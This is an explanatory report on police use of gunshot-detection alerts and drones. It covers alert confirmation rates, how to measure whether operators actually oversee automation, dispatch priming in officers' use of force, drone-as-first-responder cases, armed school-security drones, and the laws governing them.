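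According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and found evidence confirming a shooting in 122 cases (13%). They judged 47 alerts (5%) to be unfounded because the noise came from something else, such as firecrackers, and left 771 (82%) unconfirmed. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% across the months that auditors sampled.

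An unconfirmed alert can be a real gunshot or a false alarm. An alert counts as confirmed if police find a weapon, shell casings, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest on the spot, or receive an emergency call reporting the shooting. If someone fired into the air, picked up the casing and left before officers arrived, the alert would stay unconfirmed, as would an alert set off by a car backfiring in an empty street.

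The NYPD objected to judging ShotSpotter by confirmed shootings. It said later investigation may confirm more of them, but it doesn't keep records that show how many. It also said alerts get officers to victims sooner, and the auditors did find that officers reached the scene 98 seconds faster after an alert than after a call about shots outdoors. ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy, but it counts every alert as correct, including unconfirmed ones, unless a police customer reports a mistake.

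If a drone operator received 100 such alerts and approved them all, and they turned out like June's, the number of wasted flights would depend almost entirely on what actually set off the unconfirmed ones.

| What the 82 unconfirmed alerts were | Flights to real gunfire | Flights to something else |
|---|---|---|
| None was gunfire | 13 | 87 |
| Half were gunfire | 54 | 46 |
| All were gunfire | 95 | 5 |

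The truth lies somewhere between the first row and the last, and the drone's camera may not narrow it down much. By the time the drone arrives, a street where someone fired a shot and drove away looks the same as one where someone set off a firework. A wasted flight does little harm, but the alert is more dangerous if someone is in the street. After a shooting alert, an operator can mistake a jogger leaving the spot for a fleeing suspect, and officers may be seconds from stopping him.

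Operators could also dismiss correct alerts. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), which reports two experiments with a simulated drone, cites earlier evidence that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alarm. After many alerts that lead to empty streets, an operator might dismiss one about a real victim. It is hard to predict whether operators will come to trust alerts too much or too little, because most gunshot alerts are never confirmed or ruled out and operators rarely learn which ones were false.

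Waiting for a second source, such as an emergency call, would filter out many doubtful alerts, but operators would miss some real shootings and reach others later. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, 33 had no emergency call. In every 100 alerts, 13 were confirmed shootings, and an operator who launched only after a call would have missed three or four of them.

The NYPD's contract with the company doesn't measure this problem. It sets a 90% target using this formula:

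performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so its score was 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 100 alerts for fireworks, the score would have been 205/235, or 87%.

### What an accuracy figure hides

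An ordinary accuracy figure counts false alerts, but it can still be a poor measure of how well an operator supervises. If a system is right 95 times in 100, an operator who approves everything without looking is also right 95 times. An operator who catches 3 of the 5 errors and wrongly stops 2 of the 95 correct actions is right 96 times. Their scores are almost the same, although the first operator provides no oversight.

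Two override rates separate them: how often the operator steps in when the system is wrong, and how often when it is right.

| Operator | Errors caught, of 5 | Correct actions stopped, of 95 | Right, of 100 | Override rate when the system is wrong | Override rate when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0% | 0% |
| Catches some errors | 3 | 2 | 96 | 60% | 2% |
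| Stops anything doubtful | 5 | 8 | 92 | 100% | 8% |
| Stops one in 20 at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average | 90.5 | 5% | 5% |

An operator who catches all five errors but makes eight needless stops has lower accuracy than one who catches none. Whether catching the five errors justifies the eight needless stops depends on the action. Holding back a correct weapon report could leave an officer unwarned, while letting a false one through could get someone shot. An evaluation needs both the rate at which operators stop wrong outputs and the rate at which they stop correct ones, because an operator who stopped everything would catch all the errors too. An operator who steps in at random might do so as often as a careful one, but equally often whether the system is right or wrong.

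Real people can perform more like the random operator than one would hope. Participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching task rejected roughly 27% of the system's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, an estimate based on the published results. In 100 pairs, they would correct about 2 of the system's 8 errors and overturn 15 or 16 of its 92 correct answers. Their final accuracy was 78.9%, lower than the system's accuracy on its own.

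The same figures show that automation bias was only part of the problem. Participants accepted about 73 of every 100 errors the system made. In roughly 55 of those, the participant had already made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer, because the researchers had assigned the errors to pairs that were hard to tell apart. In the other 18, the participant had been right but switched to the system's answer. An operator who never deferred to software would still miss many cases where it tracked the wrong person, because two men in dark jackets look alike from 60 metres up.

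Comparing operators by override rate also takes fewer alerts than comparing them by accuracy. At the usual standards of statistical confidence, a department would need about 6,700 alerts per operator to tell the 95% operator from the 96% one by accuracy alone. Comparing how they handle the system's errors would take only about ten errors each, or some 200 alerts. But the department has to know which alerts were errors. Police often never find out whether a gunshot alert was right, and someone has to review the video to identify wrong tracks. This is one reason to plant test errors that the department already knows about.

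The count should include only overrides that took effect in time, and it should separate decisions that allow seconds from those that allow minutes. If an operator notices all five wrong tracks in a month, but three of them only after officers have reached the wrong man, the override rate for wrong tracks is 40%.

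## How a drone operator's report affects officers' use of force

A drone that only observes can still contribute to a shooting. Officers driving to a call haven't seen the person they are about to meet, so their expectations depend on the caller, the dispatcher and, in a DFR programme, the drone operator. If the operator accepts a false weapon label and repeats it on the radio, the officers arrive expecting a gun.

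### From the camera to the officer's decision

Suppose a man in a car park takes a dark object out of his pocket. On the drone operator's screen, it is a small shape in his hand, seen from above. The operator, who may have just heard an emergency call about a gun, has to decide what the object is and describe it over the radio in a few words. The officers picture the man from that description, and when he moves his hand, it affects how they interpret the movement.

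Uncertainty can be lost at any of these steps, especially when someone has to choose a label. Gillooly (2019), a researcher who trained as an emergency call-taker, describes a call that mentioned a gun in a man's waistband. The trainer told Gillooly to hurry up and enter it as "man with gun", and seconds later the dispatcher assigned seven police cars.

Such labels also seem to influence officers after they arrive. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), Gillooly later found that officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if the call centre had rated it that way. This evidence comes from real calls, but it concerns priority ratings rather than decisions to use force.

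Once officers arrive, there may be only seconds left to correct a report. Police Magazine describes a shooting in El Centro, California, in which an officer fired 14 seconds after hearing a report that a man had a gun. Once a person's hand starts to move, a radio correction is too slow. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets' training, cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun towards the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to fire back. An officer who waits to be sure may therefore be too late, which makes the earlier radio report especially important.

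### Paul Taylor's experiment

Dispatch priming occurs when what officers hear before they arrive affects how they interpret what they see. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, told the television station WRTV that he noticed this while running training simulations, where small pieces of early information could change whether officers fired.

*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2019) tested the effect in a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and averaged 11 years of police service, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Armed with a laser pistol, each officer faced a blank screen and heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespass by a man walking around a house and looking in the windows.

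About 100 officers heard nothing more. Half of the others, chosen at random, heard on the way that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. A man matching the description then appeared on the screen with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand. About half the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film, and the rest saw him point a handgun.

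The University of Colorado Denver's release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), gives the share of officers who shot the man with the phone. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that about 50 officers in each group saw the phone.

| What officers heard before the man drew a phone | Share who shot him | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
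| Trespass call only | 28% | 17–42% |
| Update: appeared to be holding a gun | 62% | 49–75% |
| Update: appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% | 2–16% |

The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences, even with groups this small. Taylor attributes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a first interpretation and overlook evidence against it. Officers with correct information rarely shot the man with the phone, so he rejects the idea that officers simply put their own safety first. He also told the Inlander's *Study* that the result undermines the idea that officers can judge fast-moving situations objectively.

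All the officers who saw the handgun fired, whatever they had heard, but Taylor noticed informally that those expecting a phone fired much later. Wrongly reporting a phone is therefore dangerous too, because an officer facing a real gun has little time to react.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an operator has to be. Suppose the man has a phone, and the operator always reports either a phone or a gun. If the operator mistakes the phone for a gun in a share *e* of cases, the expected rate of mistaken shootings is:

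mistaken shootings = 6% + (56% × *e*)

If an operator were wrong in one case in ten, the rate would be about 12%, well below the 28% for officers who heard nothing about an object. Reports would do more harm than silence only if the operator were wrong more than 39% of the time. This is a good argument for having operators report what they see, though it leaves out the danger of reporting a real gun as a phone.

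On many gun calls, however, the caller has already said "gun", so an operator who sees no gun has to change the officers' minds. Taylor gave each officer at most one update, so his experiment can't show whether a correction works as well as a correct first report. It may work less well if, as he argues, people cling to their first interpretation.

### How far a simulator predicts conduct

Other experiments support parts of Taylor's result. Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, also used simulations and found that the threat described in the dispatch message affected the decision more than the suspect's race did. Forepaugh calls the analysis preliminary.

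*A Reasonable Officer* reports a more realistic scenario in which, after the officer had shot someone else, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone and said aloud that they were filming. Of 122 participants, 25 (about 20%) shot the bystander. That is fairly close to the 28% in Taylor's group without an update, although the situations were too different to compare directly. The result suggests that mistaken shootings of people with phones don't happen only with Taylor's video.

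There are good reasons not to treat any of these percentages as forecasts. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, which used a simpler computer task, notes that its participants were never in danger and had to choose explicitly between shooting and not shooting. Officers in the field assess a threat continuously, and whether someone has a gun is only one part of that assessment. They may also be able to step behind a car or wait for a colleague. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites research on Norwegian police, who tended not to fire in real confrontations until an attack had begun.

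The difference between Taylor's groups is more likely to carry over to real encounters than the rates are. All three groups faced the same artificial situation, so its artificiality can't explain why one group fired ten times as often as another. But the difference could be much smaller when officers have cover and time to look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, associates correct decisions with looking efficiently at the right things. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect looked increasingly at the object in the suspect's hand.

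### The taco restaurant call

In Chula Vista, a drone operator correctly identified a reported gun as a novelty lighter. According to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, a witness reported a man waving a gun outside a busy taco restaurant in the middle of the day. Within a few minutes, the drone's camera had zoomed in on him. He was twirling the object and at times pointing it at himself, and then he lit a cigarette with it. The operator told the officers it was a lighter, and they approached and confirmed it.

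Until the man lit a cigarette with the object, his behaviour fitted the caller's report, and he might even have looked suicidal. A better camera might not have helped much, since a novelty lighter is made to look like a gun. The operator needed time to keep watching, and Chula Vista's drones often provide it by arriving before officers. In 2024 they reached the most urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes on average, compared with nearly 8 for patrol units, a lead of more than four minutes, though the lead on an individual call may be far shorter.

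If the operator had looked for ten seconds, before the man lit the cigarette, and radioed that the man had a gun, the officers would have taken this as a second witness confirming the first. But operators in Chula Vista can listen to emergency calls live, so the operator may have expected a gun for the same reason the officers did, which would make the two reports less independent than they seemed.

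The officers would probably have arrived with their guns drawn. If the man had then lifted the lighter to his mouth, they might have mistaken it for a pistol and could have shot him, although the same movement showed on video that it was a lighter. Or they might have reacted more cautiously, staying behind their cars and calling to him from a distance. Taylor recommends these tactics because they give officers time to find out that the report was wrong.

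The operator would have plenty of time to withdraw the report if they saw the cigarette while officers were still two minutes away, but a few seconds at most if officers were already facing the man. Chula Vista also streams the video to responding officers' phones, so they could catch the mistake themselves, though this is unlikely if they are driving or have to watch the man instead of a screen.

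### Shootings with a drone overhead

Police have shot people while drones were filming, but public accounts rarely show whether the drone affected the decision to shoot. The best-documented case is from San Francisco on 8 March 2025, when a woman reported that a neighbour with a gun had yelled at her children. According to the police department's official account, *OIS Town Hall Remarks* (Im, 2025), officers saw the man holding a gun in his back garden about 20 minutes later. His wife told them he was depressed and had been drinking. He went inside for about half an hour, then came out again and pointed the gun at a police drone above him.

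An officer on a neighbour's deck then shot at him. The gun was real and loaded, so nobody had mistaken a harmless object for a weapon. In body-camera footage described by the local news site Mission Local (2025), a colleague asked the officer whether he could see the man, and he replied, "Only his right hand." The first shot came nine seconds later. Meanwhile, the drone was filming the man as he leaned on a fence, stared up at the drone and idly waved the gun.

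The officer could have learned from the drone's video what the man seemed to be aiming at. Im's account doesn't include the drone pilot's radio messages, so it is unclear whether anyone told the officer. The drone may also have made the situation worse. The man's lawyer told Mission Local that the buzzing confused his client, who didn't know police were watching. An officer who could see only a hand might not realise that a gun swinging upwards was pointed at a drone.

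Police did not warn the man before firing. Chief Bill Scott said they had planned to use a loudspeaker, but officers fired before it arrived (Local News Matters, 2025). He said officers had seen the man point the gun toward people and believed he was a threat.

The first radio report after the shooting may also have been wrong. An officer said that the man had fired into the air, adding, "Looks like he just shot himself in the arm." Prosecutors charged the man with firing his gun, but ten days after the shooting investigators had found five casings from the officer's rifle and none from the man's gun. Mission Local describes five shots in all, which fits the lawyer's claim that the man never fired. In April 2025 Mission Local reported that a judge had ordered the man's release before trial.

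A case in Denver did involve a mistaken weapon. A relative reported that a 58-year-old man was armed and threatening people. Police spent more than an hour ordering him to drop what looked like a rifle, and an officer fatally shot him after he allegedly pointed it at the officer. The rifle was a BB gun, according to Denver7, a local television station. A police drone filmed the standoff, but Denver7 doesn't report what the operator told the officers. The team in Santa Monica recognised a BB gun by its gas cartridge, but watching for an hour may not help if nothing visible distinguishes the weapon from a real one.

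Other cases show even less about the effect of aerial reports. *Attorney general releases drone footage in Elbridge death investigation* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general released footage from an investigation into the death of a man whom sheriff's deputies shot in Elbridge in August 2026. The existence of footage doesn't mean that anyone used it to inform the deputies beforehand. In Los Angeles, a police air unit overhead didn't prevent officers from mistaking a metal pipe with a makeshift handle for a sawn-off shotgun. They shot the man after he had pretended to fire it at the air unit, according to Police1.

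None of these accounts shows that a drone operator's wrong report led to a shooting or a mistaken stop. That may be because such errors are rare, or because police seldom publish the operator's words alongside the video.

### What the operator should say

An operator can reduce the risk by describing the object before naming it, saying what is uncertain and why, and withdrawing a mistaken statement as soon as the error is clear. The officer should then repeat the correction aloud. These steps are reasonable inferences from the research, but Taylor's experiment tested very little of this directly.

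| Practice | Example on the radio | What Taylor's experiment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Describe before interpreting | "Small dark object in his right hand." | Naming the phone correctly reduced errors, but no group heard a neutral description |
| State the doubt and its cause | "Can't tell what it is, he's under a tree." | Both updates said "appeared", so there was no firmer wording to compare |
| Correct errors at once | "Correction: lighter. He lit a cigarette with it." | No group heard a correction |
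| Have the officer repeat it | "Copy, lighter." | No group repeated a message |

The message in the second row said only that a man *appeared* to be holding a gun, but it led 62% of officers to shoot him when he was holding a phone. Officers may hear "appears to be" so often that it no longer conveys doubt. Telling them that a tree is blocking the view gives them a reason to look again.

An operator who corrects a mistaken report of a gun should name the harmless object. If static cuts off the first word of "not a gun", the officer hears the opposite of what the operator meant. Having the officer repeat the message back would expose that mistake, although one officer's reply doesn't prove that the others heard the message.

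These rules need an exception for immediate danger. An operator who sees a man firing at people should say so immediately, without first describing the object's colour. Taylor thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to keep quiet about a possible weapon, and an officer who approaches an armed man without warning could die. Instead of asking operators to withhold such warnings, a department could define what they must see before calling a gun "confirmed". The Council on Criminal Justice's summary includes a similar suggestion that clearer definitions of subjective incident types could make call-takers' labels more consistent.

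A department or university with a simulator could test how well corrections work by extending Taylor's design. All the officers would hear that a man appeared to have a gun, and some would then hear a correction 30 seconds or 5 seconds before he drew a phone. Half of the officers who heard the correction would repeat it aloud. Departments could rely on corrections much more if they reduced mistaken shootings from 62% to near 6%. If the rate fell only to 40%, getting the first report right would matter more than correcting it quickly.

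### Whether observation drones reduce force

Police often say that drones make officers less likely to use force. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* argues that seeing a dangerous place in advance gives police more time to choose a response. The Montgomery County Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program* lists de-escalation among its aims. CJTTEC says more cautiously that identifying a phone or lighter from the air may reduce violence.

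The argument is plausible, and police have examples besides the taco call. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping centre. A drone arrived in 57 seconds and showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at cars, so police downgraded their response (WTOP, *‘2026 difference maker’*, 2026). In another Fairfax case, officers used a drone to keep a man with a baseball bat in view while they planned his arrest (FFXnow, 2026). If the operator can close a call without sending anyone, officers have no chance to use force on that call.

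But these examples don't show what would have happened without the drone. Officers might still have recognised the stick on arrival and arrested the man with the bat peacefully. The law centre CLJC's Berkeley review rated such evidence as anecdotal and cited stronger results from Denver's STAR programme, which sends health workers instead of police to some calls. The San Francisco and Denver shootings are weak evidence in the other direction. They show that a drone and plenty of time don't guarantee a peaceful ending, but two shootings can't show whether drones make force more or less common overall.

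Neither the Montgomery County trial described by the University of South Carolina nor Coles's trial in San Francisco measures force against the public. A trial that did would need many calls because force is uncommon. If officers used some kind of force on 1 in 100 calls of the type that drones attend, a trial would need about 4,700 calls with a drone and 4,700 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half. It would need about 35,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting a drop of one-fifth. Montgomery County's trial had 652 drone deployments. Shootings are much rarer, and even a large city might not have enough of them to study.

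Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring things that happen more often than shootings, such as how often officers point a gun at someone, how many patrol cars arrive, and how often the operator's first description of an object matches what officers find. The last measure would be especially useful because Taylor's results suggest that a drone could reduce mistaken shootings when its operator is right and increase them when the operator is wrong.

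## Drones that can use force

When a drone only observes, an officer still decides whether to use force, and may notice if the operator is wrong. If the drone carries a weapon, the operator makes that decision while watching a screen, and a mistake about who is dangerous can hurt someone within seconds.

Ordinary DFR programmes don't use drones that can use force. Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, knew of no reports of police anywhere using an armed drone violently. The closest American project is a school security system whose pilots work for a private company.

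### How Campus Guardian Angel works

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes and operates Campus Guardian Angel, a system of small drones kept in boxes around a school. When a teacher presses an alert button, pilots in an Austin control room are notified and fly the drones through the building using onboard cameras and detailed maps (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The crew includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, experienced emergency dispatchers and former members of police tactical teams. According to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*, staff investigate the alert and contact first responders while activating the drones.

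The company's founder, Justin Marston, explained how the pilots escalate to Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*:

1. They sound a siren and tell the attacker to drop the gun, lie down and surrender.
2. If that fails, they cover the attacker in pepper spray.
3. As a last resort, they fly a drone into the attacker at 50 or 60 mph, which Marston compares to a blow from a baseball bat.

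The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of an alert, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026). If nobody presses a button for the first 30 seconds, a drone that meets the target arrives 45 seconds into the attack. That could still help. Marston says most mass shootings end within two minutes, while police usually take three to eight minutes to respond.

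Doors could cause a longer delay. Blad reports that the drones can't get through a closed door unless someone opens it, though they can break windows that have no ballistic film. In a lockdown, teachers lock their doors, which would keep out the drones as well as the attacker. If the attacker is already inside a locked classroom, the drones may have to enter through a window.

### Which schools have it, and how well it works

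Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students, is the first school to try the system. Its starting date slipped several times. The Texas Tribune reported that the three Florida pilot schools would be live by the end of March 2026, and in May Marston promised an August start. In August, WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* said the drones at all three schools were "installed and being finalized". *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that remote pilots could deploy drones at Deltona by 14 October, so the system there is probably live.

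The status of the other schools is less clear. WTXL reported that the remaining two in Florida, Boyd H. Anderson and Godby, were expected to have their drones fully installed by the fall. WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026) reports that the company claimed in August to be already protecting schools in three states. But in July, Georgia had not finalised its choice of five schools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. The ninth school, in Colorado, is paying for its own system.

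Even Deltona has only partial coverage. WTXL counted 13 boxes of three drones each, in busy places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the drones had been used in simulations but never in a real shooting, and Roebuck's October report still describes the 15 seconds as an aim. There appears to be no independent test. The company had given 25 demonstrations by March, including a drill at a Texas high school with police officers and actors playing the injured. The drill was more realistic than the stationary mannequins that EFF criticises, but the company ran it itself.

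Florida plans to count violent incidents at its pilot schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Counting incidents is unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings. The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so nine schools at average risk could expect one shooting about every 700 years, or one every 70 years at ten times that risk.

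Response times are easier to measure, but they favour a pilot who doesn't stop to check the target. A better test would include fleeing students and plain-clothes officers among the actors and count how often pilots sprayed or struck the wrong person. Florida approved another $564,000 for the programme before it had any results.

### The pilot's decisions

The 15-second target covers only getting a drone to the attacker. The pilot still has to decide whom to confront and what to do. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each decision.

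| Decision | Could the pilot see a mistake? | Is there time to correct it? | Could the pilot stop it? | Is the pilot free and disposed to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm an attack | Partly, by talking to teachers and watching the video | Yes, if the drones hold back at first | Yes, by recalling the drones | Doubtful, because the company promises speed |
| Tell the attacker from a victim or officer | Often not, if people are running or several are armed | Seconds | Yes, until force begins | Doubtful, because waiting may cost lives |
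| Warn | Partly, since the person may not have heard | Usually, because a mistaken warning does little lasting harm | Yes | Probably |
| Judge compliance | Partly, since a terrified student may freeze | Seconds, or longer if nobody is in danger | Yes, by holding back | Depends on whether anyone is still shooting |
| Use force | Only if the mistake shows before the drone strikes or sprays | Less than half a second for a fast impact from 10 metres | Almost certainly not | Makes no difference once it is too late |
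| Stop | Partly, if the person's hands are visible | Seconds | Only if every pilot involved stops | Probably, once the surrender is clear |

Pilots' most frequent decision is likely to be whether an attack is real, because false alarms are probably far more common than shootings. If each of the nine schools sent one mistaken alert a year and shootings occurred at the average rate, the control room would receive about 6,000 mistaken alerts for every real shooting. Launching drones before anyone has confirmed an attack is still reasonable as long as they only observe, because a pilot can recall them and their cameras may confirm or rule out an attack faster than a phone call.

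Finding the right person is harder. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once and that attackers move quickly. By the time a drone reaches the site of an alert, the attacker may have left, and a person running down the corridor may be a student. Another consultant, Curtis Lavarello, fears that pilots will hit a fleeing student or mistake an officer for the attacker.

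Seeing a gun isn't enough to identify the attacker either. Deltona has a full-time sheriff's deputy and guardians, who in Florida are armed school staff. The deputy, Trevor Autrey, expects the drones to help him find an attacker and to distract the person while he moves in. His uniform should help a pilot recognise him, but a guardian in ordinary clothes could look like the attacker. The pilot will also have just received an alert about a shooter, so may expect to see a gun, as the misinformed officers did in Taylor's experiment.

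The warning gives the pilot a chance to catch such a mistake. A guardian might lower the gun and point to a badge. But the siren may make the spoken command hard to hear, and a student who freezes can look as if they are refusing. The pilot should have reason to believe the person heard the command before treating silence as refusal.

The pilot's last useful chance to reconsider comes before the drone attacks. At 60 mph, a drone covers 10 metres in 0.37 seconds. Even on a good connection, video and command delay could take up about 0.3 seconds of that, leaving the pilot almost no time to react. A drone starting from a hover takes longer to cover the distance, but probably not long enough for a pilot to recognise the wrong person and turn away. The pilot also can't take back pepper spray once the drone releases it, though it does less damage than an impact.

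Spray also makes the next decision harder. Marston says it will make it difficult for an attacker to see, so the person may stumble, wipe their face or reach for a wall. Any of these could look like resistance on video. If the person surrenders, every pilot with a drone nearby has to stop, and the drones may have to hover around the person until an officer arrives, because nobody from the company is there to take the gun or put on handcuffs.

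### Whether a remote operator can afford to wait

The best argument for armed drones is that the operator is in no danger. Police have shot people who were reaching for phones, and said they feared for their own safety. Enemark argues that a "tele-present" officer, who acts through a drone, has no such fear and can wait to see what the object is. The officer can also use a loudspeaker to offer a chance to surrender. Enemark cites Northern Ireland as evidence that protecting police can also protect the public. Officers there used far less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls.

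Arming the drones with pepper spray strengthens the argument. A student whom an officer mistakes for the attacker and shoots with a rifle may die, while a student pepper-sprayed by mistake would be hurt and frightened but would probably recover. Supporters also compare the drones with the current situation, in which there may be nobody to confront the attacker until police arrive. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator, thinks the drones could protect schools that have no officer on campus.

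Critics reply that distance makes force too easy. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, made this objection to North Dakota's drone law in about 2015. After police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with an explosive carried by a robot, the ACLU warned that police would overuse such machines as they became cheaper. In 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, EFF's Matthew Guariglia argues that an officer on the street at least has to face another person and draw a weapon, while a remote operator only has to press a button.

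There is little direct evidence on whether operators would feel this way. *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that operators felt physically and emotionally distant from the work but remained strongly committed to its moral values. This counts against the idea that a screen necessarily makes people callous, but it doesn't show how operators would behave with a weapon.

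A remote operator depends largely on a camera and can't observe a person's manner up close. Enemark adds that the operator can't use the mildest kinds of force. An officer on the scene can push someone back with an open hand or hold their arm, but a drone's options start with something like a spray, a Taser or rubber bullets. The operator may therefore use more force than necessary.

Self-defence can't justify a pilot in Austin using force against a person in Florida, because the pilot is not in danger. If the person shoots at the drone, the company may lose a machine worth about $3,000, and the shot may hit someone behind the drone, as EFF points out. The San Francisco man who pointed a gun at a police drone would have posed no threat to its operator either, though he might have been a threat to the officers nearby.

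The remaining justification is defending other people. Enemark accepts this, and thinks an armed drone would probably be justified against a lone sniper firing into a crowd from a tall building. A hostage-taker is a harder case for him, because the weapon might hit hostages and because an officer at the scene could negotiate or accept a surrender. The American legal test for police use of force refers to an officer "on the scene", and under a strict reading a remote officer might not be able to use it as a defence at all.

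Pilots who are defending other people face the time pressure that distance was supposed to remove. If a man has barricaded himself alone in a house, a remote operator can wait for hours with little risk of harm. But if he is shooting children, someone may die with every second of delay, and the pilot has almost as much reason to hurry as an officer in the corridor. The argument that remote operators can be patient therefore strongly supports using drones in standoffs, but only weakly supports using them in the attacks that Campus Guardian Angel is meant to stop. The case for using drones in those attacks has to rest on their speed and less-lethal weapons. The pilot can wait mainly when the shooting has paused or the person on the screen isn't visibly hurting anyone, which is also when a wrong identification is most likely.

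Private operation can also make it harder to establish who is responsible. In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, warned that when police are less personally involved in using force, it is less clear who is responsible if things go wrong, according to Common Dreams (2014). At Deltona, the school board, the state, the sheriff and the company could each blame one of the others.

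### What the law allows

Federal law has prohibited drones armed with a "dangerous weapon" since 2018. But the FAA mainly regulates outdoor airspace, so it is less clear how the ban applies to a drone that never leaves a school building. Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had already banned armed drones outright by about 2015, according to the ACLU.

Florida, which pays for the Deltona drones, makes it a felony to operate a drone with an attached weapon. The Florida Senate's *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* (2025) lists no exception to that ban for schools or police. Whether a pepper spray device counts as a weapon depends on a definition elsewhere in the state's code.

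In 2015, North Dakota became the first state to let police arm drones with less-lethal weapons. The bill's sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, according to WRVO's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015), but the final law banned only lethal ones. A decade later, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) passed with no votes against and added conditions. A person must now control the weapon remotely, and the drone must be unable to activate it by itself. Before authorising any force by drone, a police agency must also adopt a policy that names who may approve it.

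These conditions ensure that a person presses the button, but not that the person can see the target clearly or has time to reconsider. A pilot whose video feed had frozen would still meet them. The law may be stricter about the weapon itself. It defines a less-than-lethal weapon as one that creates no substantial risk of serious injury when used by a trained person, so a drone that hits like a baseball bat might not qualify.

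In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating a robotic device with a weapon, with no exemption for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, DroneXL reports, because police sometimes use remote robots to deliver less-lethal force against barricaded armed suspects. This is a fair objection to the bill as written, but it concerns slow incidents and doesn't show that police need armed drones when decisions take seconds.

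A bill that Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced in April 2026 would open a route to federal approval for police drones with nonlethal weapons. The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would keep the ban on dangerous weapons but have the FAA run a pilot programme for these drones. Justice's office gives a Taser as an example of a nonlethal weapon and argues that the drones would protect officers, captives and suspects. As of June 2026, the Senate had only referred the bill to its commerce committee, according to the bill tracker LegiList (2026). Eleven House members are backing a companion bill.

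The senator's office mentions hostage events in publicizing the Senate bill, but the text covers only active shooters, meaning people who are killing or trying to kill and would continue without immediate force. It also covers only aircraft "operated by law enforcement", so Mithril's private pilots wouldn't qualify. The FAA would have to study training, safety and effectiveness, then begin writing an approval process within 60 days of reporting the results, even if the results are bad.

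A change in New Orleans police policy on armed drones almost went unnoticed. The department's 2024 drone manual banned all weapons, and in April 2026 a police captain told the city council that its drones were unarmed. In July, 404 Media reported that a version of the manual dated 21 June had allowed weapons with the police superintendent's written approval. That version was on the department's website around the time the council voted 4 to 3 to pay for more drones. A local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members. A version dated 1 July restored the ban.

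The police said the June manual was an early draft and that they would not arm drones. They didn't explain how it came to be online. The draft would have required the superintendent's signature to fit a weapon to a drone, possibly months before anyone used the weapon. That signature would not have helped an operator who had five seconds to decide whether a man was surrendering.

### Axon's Taser drone and what followed

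EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on legislation. The federal ban makes that claim somewhat exaggerated, but Axon, the maker of the Taser, shows why EFF is worried. Enemark reports that the company, then called Taser International, discussed weapons on remote vehicles with police customers in 2016, after the Dallas killing. In 2022 it was developing a Taser drone to stop school shootings. Members of its ethics board feared that the drones would stun innocent students or be abused by hackers, and many members resigned. Axon then halted the work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

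Axon itself decided on the halt, under public pressure, so it could also reverse it. EFF's 2026 account calls the halt a pause, and neither EFF nor The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Axon has resumed. Meanwhile, another company, Mithril, took up the idea of a school drone, with pepper spray in place of the Taser, and won state money for it within a few years of the backlash against Axon.

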